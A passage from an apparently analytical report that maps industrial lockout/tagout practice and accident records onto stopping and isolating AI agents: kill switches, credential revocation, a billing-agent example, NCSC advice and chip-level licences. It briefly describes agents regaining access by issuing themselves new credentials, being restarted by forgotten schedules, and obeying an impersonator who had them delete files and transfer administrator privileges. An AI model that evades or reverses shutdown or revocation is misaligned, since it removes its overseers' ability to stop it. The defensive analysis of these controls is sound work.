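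OSHA now aims to publish a proposed rule in November 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026). The agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, labels the change deregulatory and lists the analysis of its costs, benefits and risks as "under development". Even if OSHA publishes the proposal on time, the exclusion of control-circuit devices stands until a final rule changes it.

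OSHA's 2019 suggestion probably offers a reasonable compromise. Control-based methods look most promising for short, frequent tasks at the edge of a machine, where workers often skip the lock and can pull back quickly. They look much worse for a person lying under a platform for an hour.

### Servicing without a lockout

The regulation excludes construction, agriculture, oil and gas drilling, and some other workplaces. It also does not apply to equipment that a worker has unplugged if the plug stays under that worker's exclusive control.

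The exemption for minor servicing during production covers minor tool changes and adjustments, and may or may not cover clearing a frequent jam. A task has to meet all of the exemption's conditions, and saving time is not one of them.

OSHA makes another exception where people depend on the service. In a hot tap, workers attach a branch to a pipeline while gas, steam, water or oil is still flowing through it under pressure. They weld a fitting with a valve onto the outside of the pipe, drill through the open valve and the pipe wall, then withdraw the drill and close the valve. This lets a utility connect a new street without cutting off the streets it already serves.

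The employer may skip the lockout only if it can demonstrate all of the following:

- Continuity of service is essential.
- Shutting the system down is impractical.
- Workers follow documented procedures and use special equipment that gives them proven, effective protection.

An employer that has shown how badly its customers need the gas has met only part of the test. Before work begins, it must also have a safe method of working on the live pipe.

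OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy* (2008), a manual for the agency's inspectors, also discusses defences an employer can raise against a citation, including that compliance was impossible and that it would have created a greater hazard. These defences could apply in some cases to machines that are more dangerous without power.

### What the rule assumes about the machine

An employer can skip the written procedure for a machine that meets eight conditions. The machine must, among other things, store no dangerous energy, have a single, readily identified energy source, be fully de-energized when a worker isolates that source, and need only one lock, which stays under that worker's exclusive control. A simple bench grinder might qualify. The lift needs a written procedure because the mechanic could overlook the air or the raised platform.

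Even for complicated machines, though, the regulation assumes that someone can make a complete list of the energy sources. The list can become incomplete if, say, an electrician adds a second supply to the lift and nobody updates the procedure. OSHA addresses this by requiring employers to retrain workers when a change to a machine brings a new hazard, and to have someone who doesn't use the procedure inspect it each year.

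The regulation also depends on each energy source having a fixed location. It requires workers to physically locate and operate the isolating devices, such as a wall switch or a pipe valve, so each device must be somewhere a worker can reach. Distance can delay the lockout, but the device won't move before the worker gets there.

Lockout also relies on the assumption that the machine is passive. Air may leak past a worn valve, or a colleague may throw the wrong switch, but the lift will not connect itself to another supply after the mechanic locks out the first. The hardware requirements reflect this assumption. A lock has to resist removal without bolt cutters or similar force, which is enough to prevent a mistake but not to stop a determined opponent. An AI agent that could obtain a new credential after losing the old one would violate the assumption. Even in factories the assumption is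 weakening, since OSHA's question about malware and the cybersecurity material in Z244.1 both concern people who would deliberately defeat a control.

Finally, verification works because a person can measure zero energy. A voltmeter reads no voltage, a gauge shows no pressure, and the platform rests on its pins. The test can also catch a mistake in the list of energy sources, because a forgotten second supply would produce a voltage at the motor terminals. But a meter detects only the kind of energy it measures, so a mechanic who didn't know about the air cylinder would read zero on the voltmeter and still be in danger.

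## Accident records: what stops and lockouts prevent, and how they fail

OSHA based the 1989 lockout rule on records of workers who had died or been hurt while servicing machines. Researchers have since used similar records to find out which steps people skip and whether the rule reduced deaths. They can learn a lot from the records about how accidents happen, but much less about how often a stop or a lock works, because a job that ends without an injury rarely produces a report.

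### The 1989 forecast and the cases behind it

When OSHA issued its lockout/tagout rule, it forecast that the rule would prevent about 122 deaths, 28,400 lost-workday injuries and 31,900 minor injuries a year. It estimated that failures to control hazardous energy caused 7.1 per cent of deaths and 2 per cent of other accidents in general industry, applied those shares to 1984 accident levels, and assumed that the rule would prevent 85 per cent of the resulting cases. The forecast therefore implies about 144 energy-related deaths a year (122/0.85), out of roughly 2,000 deaths in general industry.

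The United Auto Workers union told OSHA that the share of deaths among its members was 26 per cent. With that share, the same formula would have forecast about 450 deaths prevented a year. Car workers probably spend more time around large machines than most employees, so 26 per cent is likely too high for industry as a whole. The 85 per cent figure was a judgement about what good procedures could achieve, and it assumed that employers would largely follow them.

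| Figure | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|
| 122 deaths, 28,400 lost-workday injuries and 31,900 minor injuries prevented a year | OSHA's forecast |
| 72 lockout-related deaths of UAW members, 1973–1988 | The union's count |
| 83 fatality investigations, 1974–1980 | OSHA's count of cases it had investigated and judged relevant |
| 59 of 300 accident reports | Cases that government researchers chose because the reports were detailed enough |
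| 833 injured workers, 1980 | Replies to a government survey |

The UAW petitioned OSHA for an emergency rule in 1979, attaching summaries of 22 members' deaths. OSHA declined to issue one but began work on an ordinary rule. The union later submitted details of 72 members' deaths. It judged the employer's procedures inadequate in 50 and the training inadequate in 49. In another 19, the employer had adequate procedures but did not enforce them. OSHA concluded that controlling energy involves much more than choosing between a lock and a tag.

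Two instructive cases come from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency for workplace safety. In one, two workers were repairing a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal. The power had been off for ten minutes, but the flywheel was still moving when they put a metal bar into a notch on its outer casing to turn it by hand. They lost control of the bar, which flew across the workplace and killed a colleague watching from a ladder. A padlock on the power switch would not have saved him, because the flywheel was still storing energy. In another case, a worker dusting a control room bumped a toggle switch, and the door of an asphalt mixer closed on the head of a man who was changing its paddles.

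The 1980 survey reached people who had survived their accidents. Of the 833 who replied, 653 had not turned the equipment off before working on it. Among the most common reasons they gave were that stopping would take too long, that their employer did not require it, and that the task could not be done with the power off. Of the 554 who answered a question about training, 61 per cent had received no lockout instruction.

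Two of the survey's accidents happened after someone had locked out the equipment. In one, the lock was on the wrong power line. In the other, somebody had spliced a second power line into the wiring beyond the lock.

OSHA acknowledged that many accidents went unreported and that others were recorded only as burns, electrocutions or "caught-in" injuries. If investigators had found a machine running, OSHA's analysts assumed that the victim had failed to switch it off, rather than that a colleague had switched it back on. The counts of these two causes are therefore partly guesswork.

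### Which steps people miss

NIOSH's *Preventing Worker Deaths from Uncontrolled Release of Electrical, Mechanical, and Other Types*, published in 1999, covers 152 fatal incidents the agency investigated between 1982 and 1997. In 124 of them (82 per cent), workers had not fully isolated the energy or made stored energy safe. In 17 (11 per cent), they had cut the energy off but had not locked and tagged the isolating devices. In 11 (7 per cent), they had not verified that the energy was gone.

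These figures probably understate the importance of verification, because a proper check would also have revealed many of the failures to isolate.

NIOSH's *Using Lockout and Tagout Procedures to Prevent Injury and Death* (2011) describes the death of a millwright who was repairing a debarker, a machine that strips bark from logs. He had to weld new metal onto the worn teeth of the feed rolls, a repair he had never done before. The machine had six electrical sources and one compressed-air source, and he locked out only two of the electrical ones. The automatic control system still had power, and the rolls closed on his head as he leaned in between them. He had received general lockout training, but the procedures did not say where to find the seven disconnects or how to verify that the air pressure was safe.

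A safety check can also kill someone if it is done at the wrong moment. At a concrete pipe plant, workers cleaning the mixer were supposed to switch off a breaker about 35 feet away, press a toggle switch beside the mixer to confirm that it had no power, and then climb in. NIOSH's investigators concluded that the operator had switched off the breaker and gone to make a telephone call. A 25-year-old cleaner, not knowing this, flipped the breaker to turn the mixer off, but this turned it back on. He climbed in without pressing the toggle. When the operator returned and pressed it as a test, the mixer started, killing the cleaner. A lock on the breaker would have prevented the mix-up, and looking inside the mixer before the test might have prevented the death.

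The 2011 publication extended the count to 185 deaths between 1982 and 2006. It attributed 77 per cent to a failure to isolate or release energy and 17 per cent to a failure to lock and tag, and gave no figure for verification. If NIOSH kept the same categories, 14 of the 33 added deaths involved a missing lock or tag, a much larger share than in the earlier count. But 33 deaths from a programme active in only 20 states are too few to establish a trend.

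In *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing*, Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2008) reviewed OSHA's summaries of 592 incidents that killed 624 people between 1984 and 1997. In 348 incidents, clearly nobody had attempted a lockout, and in another 55, probably nobody had. In 31 incidents, a lockout attempt failed through human error. Mechanical failure caused a death despite the use of energy control procedures in only seven. The other 151 summaries had too little information to classify.

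Lockout had been attempted or a procedure was in place in only 38 of the 441 incidents that could be classified. That count alone doesn't show that lockout almost never fails when people use it, because we also need to know how often workers lock machines out on ordinary days. If they do so in a share a of all servicing jobs, the risk of death in those jobs, relative to jobs without a lockout, is (38/403) × (1 − a)/a.

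| Share of jobs with a lockout | Risk compared with no lockout |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1 per cent |

The same number of deaths could therefore occur whether lockout barely helps or removes nearly all the danger. Even an accurate value of a would not be enough to determine which is true, because workers may lock out the most dangerous jobs more often than the others. The engineering gives good reason to think that lockout works well, but accident records alone cannot establish how well. Incident studies of AI systems have the same limitation, because they also start from reported harm.

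### Whether the rule reduced deaths

In 2000, OSHA reviewed the rule and kept it unchanged. It cited UAW figures in which lockout-related deaths fell by 20 per cent a year between 1989 and 1997, and steelworkers' union figures in which they fell by 55 per cent over seven years. OSHA's summary combined the two into a fall of "20% to 55%", although a fall of 20 per cent a year compounds to 83 per cent over eight years.

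Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy*, found more serious problems. The car industry study reported only deaths after the rule took effect, so it could not show whether the decline had begun before then. The steel industry study reported lockout deaths only as a proportion of all deaths, which can fall because other deaths have risen.

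OSHA's review also cited a study of wood-products workers in Maine that compared 157 injured workers with 251 uninjured ones. The injured workers were three times less likely to work at a firm with a lockout programme. This is evidence for lockout programmes rather than for the federal rule, and firms with such programmes may also be more careful in other ways.

To test the rule itself, Bulzacchelli and colleagues examined death rates from 1980 to 2001. No standard cause-of-death code identifies a lockout accident, so they used all machinery deaths in manufacturing as a substitute. That rate hardly changed in the 1980s, then fell by 4.59 per cent a year from 1990. The rate of machinery deaths in construction, which the rule does not cover, fell by 4.53 per cent a year over the same period, so the rule may not have caused the decline in manufacturing.

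After controlling for the economy, the make-up of the workforce and the general downward trend, the researchers estimated that the rule had raised the rate by 0.05 deaths per 100,000 workers, or about seven deaths a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.14 to a rise of 0.25, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result changed little when they assumed that employers had adopted the rule gradually or started in 1988.

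The interval is consistent with a real but small benefit. If 0.05 corresponds to seven deaths, a fall of 0.14 corresponds to about 20. OSHA's forecast implied that machinery deaths in manufacturing would fall by 64 to 113 a year, from an average of 175 before the rule. The researchers were more cautious about what their method could detect, and put its chance of finding a fall of the expected size at between 50 and 80 per cent.

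They also stressed that their result does not show that lockout is ineffective. Some employers had already adopted it voluntarily before 1990, and others may have ignored the rule afterwards. In their later study of accident summaries, workers had definitely not attempted a lockout in 59.6 per cent of fatal incidents before the rule took effect and in 57.2 per cent afterwards. This is consistent with poor compliance, but the share would also have stayed about the same if deaths of every kind had fallen by the same proportion.

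Inspectors still find many lockout/tagout violations. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Releases Top 10 Most-Cited Workplace Safety Standards* (2026) lists 1,863 in preliminary figures for fiscal 2026, making the rule the third most cited. The final figure for fiscal 2025 was 2,562, which ranked fourth, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final 'Top 10' data for FY 2025*. The lower count does not necessarily mean that compliance improved. It covers only October to August, according to EHS Today's *Top 10 OSHA Violations of 2026* (2026), and the number of citations also depends on how many workplaces OSHA inspects.

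Occupational Health & Safety's *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026) attributes more than 70 per cent of violations to missing paperwork rather than missing locks, so citation figures are a poor measure of how often workers skip the lock. Missing paperwork can still be dangerous, as the debarker case shows.

There is strong evidence that cutting off energy prevents these accidents, but only weak evidence that a federal requirement to do so reduced deaths. A lockout rule protects people only where workers have the time, training and instructions to use the locks.

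### When the stop itself goes wrong

In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He set some handbrakes and left the lead locomotive running, because its engine drove the compressor that supplied the air brakes. The locomotive caught fire during the night, and firefighters shut down the engine while putting out the fire. Air then leaked from the brake system until the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the explosions and fire killed 47 people.

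Shutting down the engine was the right response to the fire. But the engine also powered the air brakes that were holding the train in place, and the firefighters had no reason to know that. Enough handbrakes would have held the train without any power, as steel pins hold up a raised platform. The engineer had tested the handbrakes with the locomotive's air brakes still on, so his test could not show whether the handbrakes were sufficient alone. A valid test required releasing the air brakes first, since they would fail without the engine.

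In November 2014, workers at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, were trying to clear a blocked pipe that carried methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical. When the blockage cleared, the liquid flowed through open valves into the plant's vent pipes and raised the pressure there. The operators attributed the high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem, liquid collecting in the vent pipes, which they routinely drained by hand. Opening the drains released the chemical inside the building, and four workers died.

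The alarms at La Porte were correct, but the workers responded wrongly because the same alarm usually had a less dangerous cause. Each harmless alarm makes the next one easier to misread, so adding more alarms would not necessarily have helped. Automatically closing the supply does not depend on the operators' diagnosis, but the system's designers must have foreseen the route the chemical takes.

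Automatic shutdown has its own weakness, since attackers can target the safety controllers, as they did with the Triton malware found in 2017.

Even the simplest stop can fail because nobody uses it. Perez describes an accident at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, on 27 February 2026. Shortly before five in the morning, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

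Pressing the button required no permission or expertise, and nothing indicates that it was broken. Perhaps the riders did not notice it, did not connect it with what they were seeing, or expected someone else to act. The video does not show which explanation is right, and each would call for a different remedy: a more visible button, clearer instructions, or a member of staff whose job is to watch. If the first passer-by had pressed the button, the man might have survived, and the stop would probably not have appeared in any accident study.

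## Comparing part by part: the AI counterparts of stop buttons, energy sources and locks

An AI agent needs access to do damage, much as a machine needs energy to hurt someone. It needs a server to run its program, a network route to other computers and credentials that those computers accept. If access is the agent's energy supply, most parts of the factory practice have an AI counterpart, though some fit much better than others.

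| Industrial element | Nearest AI counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 stop | Killing the agent's processes and cutting its network access at once | Well. Work already handed to other computers carries on, like a flywheel |
| Category 1 stop | Letting the agent program reach a checkpoint, then revoking its access | Well, if a timer revokes the access even when the program never reaches the checkpoint |
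| Category 2 stop | Pausing the agent program with its credentials still live | Very well, including the weakness |
| Emergency stop button | One control that lets anyone on duty halt the agent | Partly. A bystander can rarely see an agent going wrong |
| Energy sources | Compute, credentials, network routes, scheduled jobs, stored instructions | Partly. An agent can add to the list while it runs |
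| Stored energy | Open sessions, queued jobs, commands already sent | Well, but a queue does not run down by itself |
| Isolating device | Revoking a credential at the service that accepts it, or a firewall rule | Partly. It cuts the agent off as a switch would, but it is software |
| Lock with a personal key | A block that only the person doing the repair can lift | Poorly, unless administrators give up the power to override it |
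| Tag | A notice asking colleagues not to restart the agent | Very well |
| Verification | Trying the credentials and schedules, and reading other services' records | Poorly. No instrument gives a reading of zero access |

Scheduled jobs and stored instructions are arguably closer to start buttons than to energy sources, since neither gives an agent the power to do anything. They belong on the list because either can restart an agent after someone has stopped it. A scheduled job may also collect new credentials when it starts.

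### Killing, winding down and pausing an agent

An operating system can end a process almost instantly, without the process's cooperation. Disconnecting the server from the network at the same time also cuts off other processes the agent has started there. Neither step stops a command or an email that has already left the server.

Agents can also have something like a raised load. Suppose an agent's plan is to switch off a company's payment reminders, correct a batch of invoices, and then switch the reminders back on. If someone shuts the agent down before the last step, the reminders stay off until a person notices.

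A category 1 stop lets the agent program reach a checkpoint, where nothing is left half-done, before the operator revokes its access. Until then, as with a braking motor, the operator depends on the system that may be at fault, so a timer should cut the access after a fixed delay.

In a category 2 stop, the agent program stops sending requests to the model but keeps its place in the task, its memory and its credentials. This suits an operator who wants to review the agent's work and then let it continue. As on a machine, it is a bad emergency control because a program error, or a colleague who clicks "resume", can restart the agent with full access.

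### Telling a model to stop

An operator who types "stop" into an agent's chat window is using the counterpart of a control circuit. The agent program only adds the message to the record it sends to the model, and the loop continues if the model's output contains another request.

This can go wrong even if the model doesn't resist. The message may have to wait until a long command finishes. On long tasks, the agent program may compress the record to fit the model's text limit, and an earlier instruction can drop out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) raises this risk in its advice on agents, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions and tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone.

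A chat message can also come from the wrong person. Perez recounts how a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrator privileges. Anyone can press an emergency stop button, but pressing it does not give them control of the factory.

The agent program can instead check a stop signal before it carries out each request. This is an improvement because ordinary code ends the loop whatever the model outputs. But it is still a control circuit, since the program that checks the signal also holds the credentials, and a restarted copy may start without the signal set.

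Revocation takes effect at the payment service, which keeps a list of the keys it accepts. Once the company removes the agent's key from that list, the service rejects the agent's requests, regardless of what the model outputs or what state the agent program is in. Perez reaches the same conclusion from the legal side, and includes closing an account or cutting a connection among the measures that work this way.

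### Is revocation only another control circuit?

Revoking a key is not isolation under a literal reading of OSHA's rule, which requires an isolating device to physically prevent the release of energy. Revocation only changes a database entry, and a program then has to read that entry and refuse the request. The possibility of program errors was one of OSHA's reasons for excluding control circuits from its definition of isolating devices.

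The objection is right about the definition, but the reason behind the definition supports it less strongly. A stop button and a motor share a circuit, so one fault in that circuit can start the machine. The list of accepted keys is on the payment service's computers, where an error in the agent program does not alter it. In the Nucor Steel case, OSHA looked beyond the definition and asked whether a trapped key served the same function as a lock. A company could arrange its credentials to pass a similar test.

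The objection is stronger for the many services that check a key only at login and then issue a token, a temporary pass that they accept without rechecking the key. If tokens last 60 minutes and the company revokes the key at a random moment, the agent keeps its access for another 30 minutes on average and 60 at most. With five-minute tokens, the average falls to two and a half minutes. This supports the NCSC's advice to give credentials the shortest workable lifetime.

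Revocation also fails if the agent can reverse it. A lift cannot operate its own disconnect switch, but an agent with administrator rights could issue itself a new key. The NCSC also warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the technical controls around them.

Anyone who insists on physical isolation can unplug the network cable or cut the server's power. That meets the definition but covers less than revocation. As Perez points out, a power cut stops only what runs on that equipment, may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and leaves everything the agent has done elsewhere untouched. Revocation is probably the better counterpart of a disconnect switch, if the agent can't change the revocation list and the service checks it at every request.

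### Locking out a billing agent

Suppose a company's billing agent has begun charging some customers twice, and an engineer has to repair it. The agent program runs twelve instances side by side. Each takes an invoice from a job queue, charges the customer's card and records the payment. The agent has two credentials, a key for the payment service and a password for the customer database. A schedule starts a new run at two o'clock every morning. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

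The engineer prepares by listing everything that lets the agent act and who else relies on each item. If the company's website uses the same payment key as the agent, revoking that key stops all card sales. The NCSC recommends giving every agent its own identity, which would avoid this problem.

The engineer then shuts down the twelve instances, which take 12 seconds per invoice and together process 60 a minute. Killing them immediately could leave up to twelve customers charged without a record of the payment, and somebody would have to check each case by hand. If the instances instead finish their current invoices and take no new ones, the work ends within 12 seconds. Since one customer in twenty is being charged twice, those last twelve invoices produce 0.6 wrong charges on average. The orderly stop is clearly better here, with a timer that kills any instance still running after 30 seconds.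 If a thief has taken control of the agent, the engineer should kill it immediately and accept the doubtful records.

To isolate the agent, the engineer revokes its key at the payment service and its password at the database, blocks its network route, stops the queue from handing out jobs and switches off the schedule. The lock is a rule in the company's access system that nobody can undo any of these steps without the engineer's approval. If three people are working on the fault, restoring access should require approval from all three, as with a lockbox. A message asking colleagues not to restart the agent is only a tag, and it has no effect on monitoring software that automatically restarts crashed programs.

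Some stored energy remains after the revocation. A database connection that the agent had already opened may stay open, so the engineer has to close it. The payment service may hold charges that it has accepted but not yet processed, and the engineer has to cancel the doubtful ones. The queue also holds 340 invoices. A capacitor discharges in a few minutes, but these invoices will stay in the queue indefinitely. A restarted agent would work through them in less than six minutes. Deleting them would lose genuine bills, so the engineer moves them to a place the agent cannot read.

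| What the engineer checks | What a good result looks like | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve instances | No agent process on the company's servers, and no requests from the agent's account at the model's provider | The agent may have started a process under another account |
| Two credentials | Both services refuse them but accept a test credential | Without the test credential, a network fault could pass for a refusal |
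| Open connections | The database lists none under the agent's name | Another program may have lent the agent its own name |
| Job queue | A single test invoice is still waiting an hour later | The agent may only collect jobs at night |
| Nightly schedule | A run started by hand obtains no credentials | In the afternoon no scheduled run is active, so nothing looks wrong |

The test credential does the same job as the live circuit on which electricians try a voltmeter.

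The nightly schedule is the easiest item to miss. Suppose the engineer starts work at three in the afternoon and forgets it. The instances are gone, both services reject the old credentials, and nothing is moving in the queue. At two in the morning, the schedule starts the agent program, which collects a new key and a new password from the company's password store as usual. The payment service and the database accept them because the engineer revoked only the old ones. By then the billing code may be half-rewritten, so the run could do more damage than the original fault. OSHA's records describe a case with much the same effect, in which somebody had spliced a second power line into a machine's wiring beyond the lock.

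The engineer therefore has to bar the agent at the password store as well as at the two services. The engineer can then start the scheduled run by hand to check whether the block holds. This test carries some risk, as the death in the concrete mixer showed, so the engineer should run it with only a made-up customer in the queue. The engineer would catch anything the checks missed by reading the payment service's records the next morning.

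### The NCSC's advice and commercial kill switches

The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, after several incidents in which AI systems had taken unauthorised actions. The advice is mainly for organisations that use highly autonomous agents, and formal guidance will eventually replace it.

The NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately if an incident comes to light. Turner reports that, besides stopping the AI process, organisations may need controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the agent off from the servers that run the model. An emergency stop for an AI system may therefore already include some isolation.

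Other parts of the advice make that isolation easier. Networks should block every connection by default and allow only the ones the agent needs. A proxy, an intermediary program, can add the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. The operator can then cut off the agent's access to a service at the proxy, without hunting for copies of the credential. If the agent can't bypass the proxy, this is about as close as software comes to a disconnect switch on the wall. At the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the agent has no outside connection and uses a model on the organisation's own computers.

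The NCSC also suggests running early experiments in office hours, when people are there to watch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC warned in earlier guidance that agents can act faster than people can review their actions. An organisation that follows all of this advice can probably cut an agent off quickly. For a lockout, it would also need to decide who may reconnect the agent and test that the agent is actually disconnected.

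Companies sell products for the same purpose. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch lets the operator choose how much a stop covers, which in a factory is called the span of control. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security software company, says that someone has to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting", and that his company has been building agents with the controls the NCSC describes. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells login and identity software, told TechRadar in *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* that he hopes kill switches will be considered for Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The minister, however, expected the bill's AI provisions to focus on reporting and disclosing incidents.

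These companies have a commercial interest in such controls, so their statements are poor evidence of how well a product works when something goes wrong. A buyer could test a product by giving an agent a spare credential that the product has no record of, pressing the switch and checking whether the agent can still act.

### Off-switches in the chips

Several researchers want to build the control into the processors that run AI models. The Center for a New American Security's 2024 proposal, which Perez quotes, relies on a security module in each chip and a licence key that somebody has to keep renewing. Petrie (2024) argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that changing the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, might let existing chips support such licences within a year. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already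 had the necessary security features. But someone with physical access to the chip could bypass the firmware by attacking the hardware.

To make that harder, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each controls some piece of logic that the chip cannot do without, and each works independently:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use.
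2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid for that number only, so nobody can use an old licence twice.
3. The block checks the signature and raises its usage allowance.
4. Every operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The design withholds permission rather than sending an "off" signal, which might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded room without an internet connection.

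Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker usually has to find only one weakness, but here they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

The design is closer to a lockout than to an emergency stop. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network link does not halt legitimate work. An authority that refuses the next licence may therefore have to wait days for the chip to stop. The chip then stops for all its users, because Petrie leaves licences for particular models or tasks to future work. Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence, much as every worker has to remove a padlock from a lockbox. Someone who stole the signing keys could license chips without limit, and destroying every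 copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently.

These are all still proposals. Petrie notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture and longer to displace older chips, and that the leading chip designers would have to cooperate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls research on hardware licences for AI "nascent", and Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a pause button for governments, but accepts that the hardware version would be more robust and take longer to arrive.

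Chip licences make most sense for large numbers of processors that are out of reach of whoever wants to stop them. They would add very little for the billing agent, because the company can revoke two credentials in minutes.

### A railway instead of a single machine

The billing example treats the agent as a single machine whose owner can reach every switch. Perez thinks this is wrong for AI agents and describes four paradigms of stopping.

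On an escalator, anyone can see the danger and press the button, and stopping is usually safe. In a process plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident, so trained operators follow a fixed sequence. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others, so people in different places have to coordinate. An AI agent can present the difficulties of both the plant and the railway at once, and may also act to defeat the stop.

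Railway practice adds the most to the factory model. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, when a train stopped on the line, the rear guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, fixing detonators to the rail. These small charges exploded under the wheels of the next train, signalling its driver to stop because the halted train was blocking the line. The driver had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Petrie's chips follow the same principle and stop when they have no licence.

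On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. If an AI service's stop button only notifies staff, it should be labelled that way, and the person who presses it should get confirmation that someone has received the message.

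Perez also lists six sites where someone can halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different organisations usually control them. The company in the billing example controls the interfaces and perhaps its own server, while the model's provider controls the model and the servers it runs on. Requests already issued may still go through after the provider stops the model, and the agent program may try another tool if the company blocks one. Perez concludes that no halt at a single site stops the whole system.

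The company can stop its billing agent from charging cards while the model goes on answering thousands of other customers, just as a mechanic can lock out a lift without shutting down the power station. Lockout is a good model as long as one organisation controls every route by which its agent can act, and the hard part is listing all those routes.

Perez's picture fits better when no single organisation controls all the routes, for instance when agents from several companies work together or when other people hold copies of the weights. Railways dealt with this by giving controllers a view of the whole line and setting rules that bound every driver on it. A model's provider lacks that full view because it can see the requests that reach its own servers, but not what other companies' agent programs do with the answers.

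## Computing practice: tasks stopped halfway

Killing an agent program does not take back the requests it has already sent or finish the record it was writing. Anyone who knows this has a reason to hesitate before stopping an agent, whereas ISO wants people to press an emergency stop without weighing its effects. Check Point, a security company, warns that users will try to bypass safeguards that interrupt useful work too readily, according to the Finnish trade site ETN.

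Database engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because a crash leaves work unfinished just as a deliberate kill does. Their methods can make a sudden stop much safer, though each covers only some kinds of unfinished work.

### What remains after a kill

Suppose someone kills the agent that is moving customer records from an old database to a new one. It may leave behind:

- a request in flight, such as a command to copy 500 records, which the new database may still carry out with nobody waiting for the answer
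- queued jobs, such as emails that the mail service has accepted and will send when their turn comes
- a database lock, which has nothing to do with padlocks but reserves records so that no other program can change them
- a partly written record, such as a customer with a name but no address.

As with the billing agent, requests in flight and queued jobs are a kind of stored energy. An opinion article in Gulf News warns that a problem can seem to be over because the dashboard is quiet, while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

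Unlike stored energy, a partly written record is damage that has already happened, and someone has to complete or reverse the write. A leftover lock does harm by blocking other programs, which is almost the opposite of how stored energy does harm, by setting things in motion.

The comparison also fails at verification. A technician can use a voltmeter to check whether a capacitor is charged, but an operator often can't find out whether an in-flight request has taken effect.

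*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on interrupting agents, separates the agent's own state from the state of the world. The agent's state is text, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, but the world can be restored only as far as the agent's actions allow.

### What the standard tools guarantee

An atomic transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. If the agent stops before the final "commit" command, the database discards the changes and releases the locks, so nobody sees a half-finished change, such as a customer without an address. The guarantee covers only the database, not an email that the agent sent in the meantime.

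Moving a customer between two databases takes a two-phase commit. A program called the coordinator asks both databases to prepare. Each one checks that it can make the change, saves it, locks the records and answers yes or no. If both answer yes, the coordinator records the decision and tells both to commit.

Once a database has confirmed that it can commit, it can no longer cancel by itself, because the coordinator may already have sent the other database a commit instruction. If someone kills the coordinator at that moment, the records can stay locked until it comes back, a problem engineers call blocking. An emergency stop for an agent should therefore leave the coordinator running, which is possible only if the coordinator is a separate program from the agent.

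Most companies don't let outsiders lock records in their systems, so a task that spans several companies needs another method. A saga, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, splits the task into steps that take effect immediately and pairs each with a compensating step. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight falls through, the agent can cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't unsend the email, and a correction only helps if the customer reads it. Similarly, once a payment has settled, the payer can ask for a refund, but that is a new payment, which the payee may refuse or be unable to make.

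Revoking an agent's credentials isolates it and stops further damage, but it also stops a saga's compensating steps if they use the same credentials. A separate program with its own, narrower access should run those steps after a person has checked which of the agent's steps took effect.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state from which the program can resume. An AI agent restored from a checkpoint does not have to start again, but restoring it does not undo what it has already done to other systems. If the agent made a payment after the last checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again.

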